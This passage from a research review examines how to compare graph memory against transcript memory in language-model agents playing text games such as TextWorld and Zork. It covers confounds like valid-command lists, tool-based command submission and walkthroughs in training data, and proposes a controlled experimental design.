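MemPlan uses a classical planning program, not the language model, to choose actions. A small model turns the game's text into triplets, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For an object the agent hasn't found, the software inserts a placeholder and lists places where it might be. It also stores failed searches, so the planner doesn't check an empty fridge twice. On seven TextWorld tasks, removing the record of failed searches lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.64, and the agent repeated 12 checks per run. Removing the ranking of likely places left the score at 1.00 but raised the number of steps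 from 31 to 38.

MemPlan also beat AriGraph and an agent given its full history on these tasks. That comparison can't isolate the value of the triplets, because the other agents, unlike MemPlan, let a language model choose the actions. MemPlan needs a complete description of each action's conditions and effects, which doesn't exist for a game like Zork.

### What makes comparisons unfair

Small additions to a prompt can change an agent's score more than adding a memory does. Cui and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the same TextWorld games with and without the extra information that other benchmarks supply. It scored 18% with their minimal prompt, 32% with a list of command patterns and 39% with a list of the currently valid commands.

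A list of valid commands also reveals part of the game's state. If "take apple" is on the list, the apple is within reach, whatever the agent remembers. These lists can hide differences between memories, even when every agent receives a list. GiG, MemPlan and *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* all use such lists.

Hand-written rules also make it harder to compare graph memory with plain text memory. AriGraph scored lower without its list of unexplored exits, so some of its advantage over a transcript may come from the exit rules, which software could also apply to a transcript. Graph agents often make more model calls too. Ariadne makes five per step, and a transcript agent with the same number could use some of them to work out where things are before it acts.

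The way an agent submits its commands can also distort the comparison between graph and plain text memory. When several recent Claude models play in plain text, they tend to continue past their first command and invent the game's replies. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8, Cui and colleagues found this in 478 of 1,100 responses, and the average score on comparable games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. Requiring the model to submit each command through a tool solved the problem. If an agent with graph memory used such a tool and an agent with transcript memory didn't, the graph would appear to have caused a large gain that came from the tool.

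Few studies run enough games to detect moderate differences. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of reusing experience, none of them a graph, using the same model and the same number of episodes and steps for each. This is a fairer design than most, but the method that keeps full transcripts of past episodes in the prompt averaged 5 points on Zork I with 30 episodes of 30 steps, 41.3 with 50 episodes of 50 steps, and 5 again with 70 episodes of 70 steps. Gerrits ran each model five times per prompt, but the chatbots could consult their earlier chats, so the runs may not have been independent.

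Walkthroughs in the training data are the hardest problem to remove. On its first step in Zork I, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think the model's lead over older models comes less from this knowledge than from its ability to return to the remembered sequence after something goes wrong. Models may also remember a game incompletely. In Gerrits's study, Claude noted that Zork's maze has a specific solution but then tried directions one after another. A model that remembers a game's map has less use for a graph of it, so tests on famous games probably understate how much a graph would help in an unfamiliar one.

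### A test that would isolate the graph

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, used a suitable experimental design for a related question. They kept the agent and its model fixed, gave it no predictions of the game's next text, noisy predictions or perfect ones, and compared its commands with a teacher's. Compared with having no predictions, noisy ones made the agent worse and perfect ones made it better.

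A test of graph memory could work the same way. Only the memory in the prompt would change between versions, while the model, instructions, command format and number of model calls would stay the same. No version would receive a list of valid commands. The test would include four comparisons, each to answer a different question.

| Versions compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Transcript and graph, against transcript alone | What a graph adds when the model can reread everything |
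| Recent text and graph, against transcript alone | Whether a graph can replace the transcript |
| Recent text and graph, against recent text and a prose summary of the same length | Whether the triplet form matters |
| Recent text and the true seen graph, against recent text and the agent's own graph | What false, missing and stale triplets cost |

Adhikari and colleagues' agents gained little from a correct graph of what they had seen so far, but they were reinforcement-learning agents playing small cooking games. A language model that reads triplets as plain statements may be more affected by errors in them.

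The games would have to be new so that no model had read a walkthrough. TextWorld can generate any number of them, and they could include large maps, objects that other characters move and clues that make sense only later. Newly written games would test whether the results hold for less regular prose.

Researchers need about 200 independent games per version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 90% at the usual significance level. Testing every version on the same games would reduce this number somewhat.

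Agents with different memories also end up in different situations, which makes it hard to tell where a better score comes from. Researchers could add a second test where every version chooses the next command from the same recorded history. They could pick moments when the choice depends on an earlier fact, such as the return to the kitchen after the cook has moved the knife, and check the stored triplets at those moments.
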